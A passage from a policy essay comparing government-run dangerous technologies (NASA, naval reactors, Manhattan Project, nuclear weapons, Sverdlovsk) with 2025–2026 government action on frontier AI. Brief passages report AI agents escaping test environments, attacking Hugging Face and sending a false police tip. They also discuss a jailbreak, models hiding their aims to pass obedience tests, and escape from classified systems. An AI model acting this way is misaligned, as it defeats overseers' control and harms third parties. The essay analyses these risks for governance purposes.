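The reforms were also incomplete. The Commission wanted a safety office independent of NASA's programmes, and NASA created one. But the programmes still funded the safety staff who checked them, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003). Congress's auditors had criticised this arrangement in 1990. In 2002 a task force suggested making an independent safety body one of three parties whose approval was needed to certify a launch, which would have let it stop any flight. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia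 broke up on its way home, killing another seven people.

### Licensing other people's projects and owning one

Cases like these support the argument that government agencies are cautious when they license other people's projects and less cautious when they own the project. When a drug reaches the market late, the company loses sales, but the FDA's staff keep their jobs. An owner's budget and its managers' careers depend on the project going ahead. The owner gets most of the blame for a delay, but can spread the blame for an accident among everyone who approved the decision. Reputation adds to the pressure to go ahead, since NASA was known for flying, while the FDA is known for keeping people safe. An owner also controls what outsiders learn about the project. Congress recognised part of the problem in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated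 nuclear power, and gave the licensing to a separate body.

The US Navy's nuclear reactors don't fit this argument well. The government owns them and civilian regulators don't license them, yet the Navy reports thousands of reactor-years of operation since the 1950s without a reactor accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board chose the naval reactor programme as one of its three examples of organisations that manage high risks successfully.

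Its structure differed from NASA's. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led it for about three decades, held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so an admiral who wanted a ship sooner couldn't simply overrule him. The programme looks after each reactor from design to disposal, so it can't pass the results of a shortcut on to someone else. Its director now normally serves eight years, longer than one presidential term. The safety record has continued since Rickover left in 1982, so it doesn't depend on him alone.

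The Soviet navy owned its reactors too and had several serious accidents. One aboard the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight sailors within weeks. The Soviet Union was rushing to catch up with the United States, which matches what the race models predict for a laggard. Government ownership is therefore compatible with both very good and very bad safety.

The American record is limited evidence about AI. The Navy reports on itself, and much of its reactor programme is secret. The Navy has also spent decades refining one family of reactors whose physics engineers understand, while a frontier AI project would build something new every few months. Still, the programme shows that a government can be careful with its own dangerous technology when the people responsible for safety have enough power and stay long enough to answer for their decisions.

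### What to check in a national AI project

An assessor should first find out who could stop a training run against the project director's wishes. A safety authority needs its own budget and a head whom the director can't dismiss. It also needs to see every waiver and hear directly from engineers, including those who work for contractors. A national project would probably rely on AI companies for much of its expertise, and a company hoping for the next contract would be in the same position as Thiokol, whose managers overrode their engineers' objections to launching Challenger. The assessor should also ask whether the project could get an exemption from the legislature as easily as the Tellico Dam got one from the Endangered Species Act.

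The type of deadline also matters. The FDA's target dates are for making a decision, which can still be a rejection, whereas a date for finishing a model assumes approval. If a president has promised a working system by an election or before China has one, any safety test could prove embarrassing. The plan should set out what the team must prove before each stage of training and internal use, so that nobody has to prove the model is dangerous in order to stop it. One good sign would be that the project had already postponed a published date for safety reasons, before any accident.

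Blame for delay would fall on a national AI project much faster than it falls on the FDA. Legislators would ask each month whether a rival was catching up, and if the project also built weapons, secrecy could keep its accidents out of the news. A head of government can counter this by saying publicly, in advance, that officials may give up some of the lead to make the system safe. How the project treats people who slow it down matters more than the announcement. Kelsey got a medal for holding up thalidomide. McDonald lost his post at Thiokol after telling the Rogers Commission about the engineers' objections, and got it back only after members of Congress protested. A proposed AI project has no such record yet, but an assessor can look at what happened to staff who held up earlier programmes run by the people chosen to lead it.

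## Judge a government by its military purpose

Officials running an AI project for national defence would worry that each delay could let an enemy get there first, which a drug reviewer asking for another year of trials doesn't have to consider. Any national project would probably acquire a military side. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that national security officials will probably see the importance of AGI before elected politicians do, and will want to control it because it is a route to power, as nuclear weapons were.

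### How a military aim makes delay harder

A defence ministry that falls behind may expect to lose a war, whereas a company would lose customers. In the race models, the ministry's situation corresponds to high enmity. After a defeat, an official who had insisted on three more months of tests would get no credit for it.

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can object. An enemy could exploit a list of a weapon's faults, so a military project has a good reason to hide them. But hiding them from the enemy usually means hiding them from independent scientists, legislators and most of the project's own staff. Saunders, who used to work on alignment at OpenAI, points out in *Principles for the AGI Race* that Congress mostly didn't know what it was paying for during the Manhattan Project. Saunders thinks "the enemy might find out" should justify such secrecy only when officials can describe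 a specific threat based on current intelligence.

The rival is secretive too, so officials have to guess how close it is. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives an example from the Manhattan Project. When the Americans got their first nuclear reactor working in late 1942, they feared that the Germans had done so years earlier and might have stored enough radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of the leading atomic scientists had started theoretical work on the same kind of weapon, including which radioactive substances were easy to make and which the body would absorb. In fact Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Americans dropped the work only after further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try such an attack.

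In the 2013 race model, teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability take fewer risks. The scientists of 1943 took more, because they assumed the worst about what they didn't know.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project also faced a danger that would have killed its own side along with everyone else. In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that an atomic bomb would create heat unprecedented on Earth. That heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen until the fire had spread around the world. The hydrogen in the oceans might fuse too.

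Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to cross the country by train and tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's reactor research. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the race models' terms, his enmity was below 1, even during a world war.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the answer in a secret report. A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. They therefore calculated a "safety factor":

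safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The fire spreads below 1 and dies out above it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they came into contact, that each reaction released the largest possible amount of energy, and that all of it stayed nearby to heat the air. They compared this with the energy that hot electrons give off as X-rays, which escapes because air is transparent to X-rays.

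Even with these assumptions the factor stayed above 1, with a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. The bombs of the time heated the air to a few million degrees. The physicists estimated that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to reach the dangerous range, and a further effect that cools the electrons would stop the reaction even then.

People close to the work expressed very different levels of confidence. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, said of atmospheric ignition that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. A 1959 magazine article claimed that Compton would have let the project go on only if the odds of disaster were below three in a million. Bethe called this nonsense because ignition was "simply impossible". Yet the report by Konopinski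 and his colleagues concludes that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments make further work "highly desirable".

They were right about the experiments. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that no data existed on the relevant reactions at the time of the first test, in July 1945. The three physicists wrote their report the following year, although they and Bethe had done earlier calculations. In the early 1950s, a purpose-built accelerator at Oak Ridge finally measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they fused less readily than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters what the figures were for.

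The scientists who checked the danger were also building the bomb, and nobody outside the project reviewed their result. Teller raised the problem, helped to settle it and wanted to build a much larger bomb. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe credits Teller with putting Konopinski, a very good calculator, on the question. Ord thinks the scientists were open to motivated thinking because the bomb would help their country win. He suggests that the project could have done better without giving up secrecy, by asking one group to make the strongest case against going ahead and a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch.

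Ord supports his doubts with a mistake the Los Alamos scientists made in 1954, when they expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons. They assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in its fuel, would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the other form, and the bomb yielded three times what they had predicted. Ord argues that with humanity at stake, the chance of a serious error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, and that Bravo makes it hard to claim it was.

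The comparison is a little unfair, because the Bravo team relied on its best guess about lithium-7, whereas the ignition team assumed the worst about every reaction it considered. But assuming the worst doesn't protect against leaving a reaction out. Wiescher and Langanke note that Konopinski and his colleagues missed the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. That reaction couldn't have set the air on fire, but an independent team would have had a better chance of finding any missed reaction that could.

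This is good evidence that a military project under great pressure will investigate a catastrophic danger when its own senior scientists raise it, but very weak evidence that it will slow down. The check occupied a few physicists, caused no significant delay and gave the answer everyone wanted, so nobody had to decide what to do about a 1% chance of catastrophe.

### Going on without Germany

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. That fear was reasonable in 1942, when Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs the next year. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's technical and economic means, but the Americans couldn't have known that. Germany decided against a full bomb programme the same year the United States began one.

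By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while there was any definite possibility that it was wrong. In June the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that they "had been" in a serious race with Germany. In November an Allied scientific mission examined captured papers and laboratories and found that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. The project did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place ten weeks later.

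Groves's position had some logic. Suppose that facing a German bomb without having one would have been 100 times as bad as continuing an unnecessary project. Then he should have continued until the chance of a German bomb fell below 1%, and a lack of evidence seldom makes anyone that sure. But this threshold assumes that an unnecessary project does little harm. If continuing had itself brought a 10% chance of a disaster as bad as a German bomb, he should have stopped once the chance of a German bomb fell below 10%. An AI project near the brink could carry that kind of risk, and its director may still reason as Groves did.

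The aim of the project had also changed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, describes in *Rotblat Account* a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year, when it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted them, and the intelligence chief admitted the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed on Christmas Eve.

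Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*. Rotblat says the most common reason the others stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Each of these reasons would apply in an AI laboratory.

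Secrecy probably helped too. A colleague who was thinking of leaving couldn't learn that Rotblat had already decided to leave. In 1945, Leo Szilard and other scientists petitioned President Truman to let Japan respond to surrender terms before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him. Saunders recounts that Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

The ignition question looked settled by 1944, so this history doesn't show that the project ignored a known risk of accident. The reasons for stopping were moral and strategic, and the country was still fighting Japan. But the case does show that a project can outlast the threat that justified it and be given a new purpose within months. Saunders suggests that anyone in such a race should write down in advance the conditions for leaving it, such as a large lead or a change in the rival, and plan how to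 stop. If the Manhattan Project had done this in 1942, Groves would at least have had to explain why the failure of the German programme didn't meet the conditions.

Some unsafe habits at Los Alamos persisted even without a rival close behind. A few days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto an assembly around a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a shell around the same core when the screwdriver slipped, and he also received a fatal dose. Los Alamos stopped doing such work by hand only after this second accident.

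### Locks, crashes and close calls

The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons within 15 years of building its first. Its armed forces wanted them to work whenever ordered and not to explode otherwise. Each extra lock or safety switch makes an accident less likely, but it also adds a part that could fail in a war. For a long time the military gave more weight to reliability than to safety.

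In 1960 members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, with little more than one American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. The Navy's submarine missiles had no comparable control until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had fitted locks to its Minuteman missiles but kept the code at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this.

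Safer bomb designs also arrived slowly. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs completed most of the steps towards detonation. A government engineer later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1966 and 1968 bombers crashed in Spain and Greenland, and the ordinary explosives in some of their bombs went off and scattered plutonium. In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard that new weapons should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in a crash or fire. The first bomb with the modern safety system entered service in 1977. A panel reporting to Congress found in 1990 that only about half the stockpile had it.

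In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of these weapons to test two theories of accidents. One was Perrow's theory of inevitable accidents, and the other came from researchers who had studied unusually safe organisations. For example, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, described how aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers avoid accidents through training, backups and constant attention to error.

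Sagan found many more close calls than the public knew about, although the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion had seemed to favour the second theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

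Sagan also found that safety measures could create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. The bomber that crashed in 1968 was on this mission. If it had hit the radar and its explosives had gone off, commanders in the United States might have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, partly because people who feared blame or wanted to protect their service's reputation often failed to learn from close calls.

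The opposing case rests on the safety record. No accident in any country has caused a nuclear explosion, and safety improved. The Air Force stopped routine flights with nuclear weapons after the crash at Thule, and later bombs were much harder to set off. This is evidence, but weaker than it seems. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 2% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a slightly better than even chance that none caused one. Some of the early bombs were also travelling without their nuclear cores, so they couldn't have caused a nuclear explosion.

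### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

Enough of the record of these American cases eventually became public for Sagan and others to study them. The Soviet Union hid far more about its biological weapons programme. In 1975 it joined a treaty banning such weapons, while secretly expanding the programme. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died.

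Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records. Local doctors therefore didn't know that the patients they were treating had breathed in the spores. Two pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map in *Science* showing where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line.

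Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, gave a second-hand account of the cause. He said workers had taken out a clogged filter, and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. If so, it was an ordinary mistake that a good log and a proper handover would have prevented.

A government's response to an accident matters more for judging a military project. After Challenger, NASA faced a public commission and stopped flying the shuttle. After Sverdlovsk there was no public inquiry, and the programme moved its anthrax production to Kazakhstan, where Alibek ran a larger plant. Leaders couldn't openly investigate the accident without admitting that they were breaking a treaty. A government that signed limits on AI and secretly exceeded them would have the same reason to conceal a loss of control, and other developers might then repeat the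 mistake that caused it. A democracy is less able to hide 66 deaths in one of its cities. But the US kept details of the Goldsboro crash secret for decades, and an AI might escape from a classified computer without causing any deaths that would reveal the escape.

### What military organisations do well

Defenders of military control can reply that armed forces are better than companies at discipline, security and spending on a problem until they solve it. The US Navy's reactor record supports them on discipline. There is also evidence on accountability, because few companies punish a close call that harmed nobody as severely as the Pentagon did in 2008. The year before, an Air Force crew had unknowingly flown six nuclear missiles across the United States, and nobody noticed they were missing for about a day and a half. After a second lapse, involving parts for nuclear missiles, the defence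 secretary forced out both the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general.

An order can also slow a military programme quickly. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded with similar cuts about a week later. No company could make its rivals feel safe enough to respond that way. But Bush acted as the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union was falling apart. His example is good evidence that a government will slow down when it no longer fears its rival, but that is little help if it still fears its rival near the brink.

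Ord estimates that at its peak the Manhattan Project employed 0.1% of the American population and used about 0.05% of the country's economic output. It pursued several routes to the bomb at once so that one failure wouldn't stop it. The same share of output today would be about $15 billion a year, which would pay for a great deal of alignment research along several lines. But the Manhattan Project spent its money to finish sooner. A military AI project would spend this way on alignment only if it considered alignment necessary to win.

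Military security is weaker than its reputation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed knowledge of how to detonate a plutonium bomb. Secrecy had kept independent physicists and most of Congress away from the project, but it did not protect the bomb's design from the country that would become the United States' main rival. A military AI project could likewise face less outside criticism than a company does without gaining a longer lead.

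The people in charge also matter. The essay on government control of AGI quotes Dave Kasten's distinction between two kinds of American security official: those who have managed nuclear deterrence carefully for decades, and those like the officials behind the Iran-Contra affair, who secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua against the wishes of Congress. An assessor should find out which kind runs the project, since secrecy makes the second kind much harder to catch. The essay also says governments are more patient than companies, but warns that they would bring a history of distrust and war into the race.

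### Weapons that obey and AI that may not

A nuclear weapon has no aims of its own, so its safeguards protect against outside threats such as thieves, rogue officers and fires. An AI system may work against its own restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from their test environments. Physical locks and guards would still help to stop theft, but safety staff trained on weapons could easily build a project that is very good at keeping people out but poor at containing the system.

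Engineers can also learn much more about a bomb than about an AI system before it is used. They can drop the bomb, burn it and measure each switch, and its behaviour won't depend on whether they are watching. An AI system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence that could justify a dangerous step. Near the top is a theory good enough to estimate the risk precisely, which nuclear physicists had and AI researchers probably won't have. Near the bottom is an argument that no independent expert has examined. The ignition calculation had almost no outside review, but it rested on a strong theory. A classified AI project could easily have as little review and no such theory.

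Commanders have a reason to care about controlling AI that they lacked with nuclear weapons. Generals resisted locks on nuclear weapons because a lock could stop a bomb from working in a war. But an AI system that disobeys is useless to a general, so work on making it follow orders would also make it a better weapon. That could bring alignment research more money and attention than a company would give it. However, commanders would mostly test for obedience in exercises, and a system that was hiding its aims would pass. They might also treat a model's tendency to refuse dangerous orders as a fault and remove it.

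An accidental explosion at Goldsboro would have been a terrible local disaster, but the United States would have survived it. An AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it as badly as its enemies, much as a burning atmosphere would have. A government that understood this would have Compton's reason to prefer losing the race. A few physicists could answer Compton's question within months, but an AI project may have to decide while experts still disagree about whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 20%. Officials who fear the rival will be tempted to use the lower figure. The project's leaders should say publicly beforehand who will choose the figure and how high it must be for them to stop.

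## Check how governments have acted on frontier AI

By early December 2026, no government had faced that choice over its own system, because none ran a leading AI project. American companies built the strongest models, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba built China's best. The nearest thing to an American national project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 to build AI for scientific research at the national laboratories. Governments' record on frontier AI therefore consists of the rules they set for companies, the AI they bought and the research they funded.

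### What Washington has asked of developers

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government before they trained a model with very large amounts of computing power and to share their safety tests, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Officials would hear about a training run in advance but couldn't stop it. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

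US government testing of AI models before their release has continued since Biden left office. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under Biden as a safety institute, has voluntary agreements with major developers to check their models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. The order set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but with this one the administration went beyond declining to regulate AI and tried to stop states from regulating it.

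Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier AI planned for 21 May 2026 because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not create a compulsory licence.

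The order does little to slow companies down. Participation is voluntary, and a company that already planned a month of testing before release loses no time. It can also use the model internally during those 30 days. The tests cover hacking, but the order doesn't mention loss of control. It directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, but less than six weeks later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

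The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the new order the most far-reaching federal move into the AI market so far. Biden's order did not encourage companies to hand over the models themselves, and officials learn more from testing a model than from reading a company's report on it. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that the new order was oversight, which it said would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

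Officials moved much faster once they saw a specific danger in the jailbreak of Fable 5. The model's suspension that June is the clearest case of the American government slowing a frontier developer. But the suspension affected the sale of one model, and officials were worried about hackers, so it is weak evidence about whether they would stop a training run over alignment.

Amodei wanted the government to do more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days after the order, he asked for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, modeled on aviation regulation. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

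When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump refused. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as KSL reports. After the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact with the companies, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If that period began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force won't run a research laboratory. Trump told it to keep America ahead and to protect the public, which is close to the mixture of promotion and regulation that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. Clayton has experience of policing an industry from running the Securities and Exchange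 Commission, but he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The administration's main argument is that China would use any American delay to catch up. If China then built superintelligence first, American caution would have achieved nothing, and China might take less care. The argument is strongest against an indefinite pause that binds only American companies while Chinese developers continue. Even a short delay could matter if AI systems were close to superintelligence and improving themselves quickly.

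Supporters of slowing down reply that China is too far behind to benefit from a modest delay. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, makes this point about Amodei's proposal. The estimates given earlier for companies allow a rough check. Amodei put the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most, and the AI Futures Project expected a legal wait of 60 to 90 days to delay automation by two to five months. Even with the shortest lead and the longest delay, the United States would still be a month ahead.

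A month isn't much, and the calculation assumes that China neither speeds up nor steals a model. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a desperate laggard may also gamble as the gap closes. But most combinations of those estimates leave a lead of several months. The figures support a limited legal wait much better than an indefinite national pause. They come from people who want to slow down, and nobody outside China can test the models its companies haven't released.

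Its chip policy weakens the administration's case. The administration restricts China's access to advanced processors but has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, and perhaps they do. But a government that thinks its lead is too valuable to reduce for safety tests should explain why it can reduce it for exports.

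### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a defence ministry treated a supplier that wanted to keep some safeguards. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

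In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its objection was partly technical. Amodei told officials that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, these threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered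 every federal agency to stop using its products.

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two laws in early March, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but did not accept that it could impose these penalties.

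The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It found that this law, unlike the law in the California case, didn't require the supplier to intend harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and accepted the Pentagon's concern that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

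The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem, but the refusals still counted against the company. Refusals are one of a model's safeguards, so the ruling lets the Pentagon treat a safeguard as a security risk even when the supplier means no harm.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that a company can't promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive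 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed similar rulings before.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about who should decide how the military uses AI, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says Anthropic's terms bar battlefield management and weapons development, work that many military suppliers do. A military that depended on a model that might refuse an order in battle would have a real problem.

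The Pentagon could have ended the contract without penalizing Anthropic. It kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model was a danger. Other suppliers will have noticed the penalty. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers to please NASA, even though nobody had threatened to bar the company from other government work. Anthropic could refuse because it had many other customers. A smaller contractor might drop its objection before anyone outside the company heard of it.

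The dispute is weaker evidence about alignment. Both limits restricted how people could use Claude, and neither would have slowed its development. The objection about reliability is more relevant, since an AI project close to disaster would depend on engineers telling commanders that a system wasn't ready. In this case a supplier did tell them, and Hegseth replied that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

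### China's rules and the talks with Washington

China also rejected the call for a slower pace. Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, and the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Amodei had proposed that laboratories in the United States and other democracies coordinate first and bring in China later. A country that is behind has good reason to suspect that limits written by the countries ahead would keep it behind, however dangerous it thinks AI is.

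Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to follow content rules. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment, so officials can hold up a launch. The American order of June 2026 doesn't give officials that power. But the Chinese measures exempt research and internal use that doesn't reach the public, so they don't restrict the internal development of frontier models.

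In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments published almost the same terms, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Both sides committed to exchanging views again in November, but neither promised to limit what it trained.

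Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would help the US and China avoid misunderstandings and share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Biden and Xi had publicly agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers far more decisions, but without a text neither side can hold the other to it.

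Sharing test methods could help alignment, because each country would learn how to spot dangerous behaviour without learning how to build a stronger model. The incident channel is harder to use. To warn Beijing that an unreleased system had escaped, Washington would have to admit that an American company had such a system and had lost control of it. The Soviet Union hid the Sverdlovsk leak for similar reasons. The American government would also first have to learn of the escape from the company. After Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false tip to a police website, the White House said that reporting such incidents was "not optional", but its June order does not require it.

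At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it".

### Britain and the European Union

The British government has funded testing and research but hasn't given itself power over developers. In 2023 it set up a safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models by agreement with the companies. Its technical staff can find dangerous behaviour, but they can't block a release or a training run. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which has £15 million from the government and its partners to fund outside research on keeping advanced AI under control. That sum is very small compared with a frontier company's budget.

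The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

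On paper, these are much stronger powers than the American government has. They were only four months old in early December, so there is little evidence yet of whether the Commission would use them against a leading American model while the White House opposed it. They also depend on access to the European market, so a company could keep its best model out of Europe and still use it to build the next one. The Act doesn't cover AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so a European defence project would be exempt from the rules that bind companies.

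### Where the public money goes

Spending is a better guide than speeches to what a government wants, but the spending categories don't match neatly. The table uses the amounts governments announced, except for the American defence figure, which comes from an analyst at the research firm PitchBook whom KSL quoted in October 2026.

| Purpose | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US defence: autonomous systems and AI | $13.5 billion | Reported October 2026 |
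| US institute for testing AI, now CAISI | Up to $10 million | 2024 budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | 2025–26 |
| UK Alignment Project | £15 million | July 2025 |
| UK supercomputer in Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | June 2025 |
| EU fund for very large AI computing centres | €20 billion (planned) | February 2025 |

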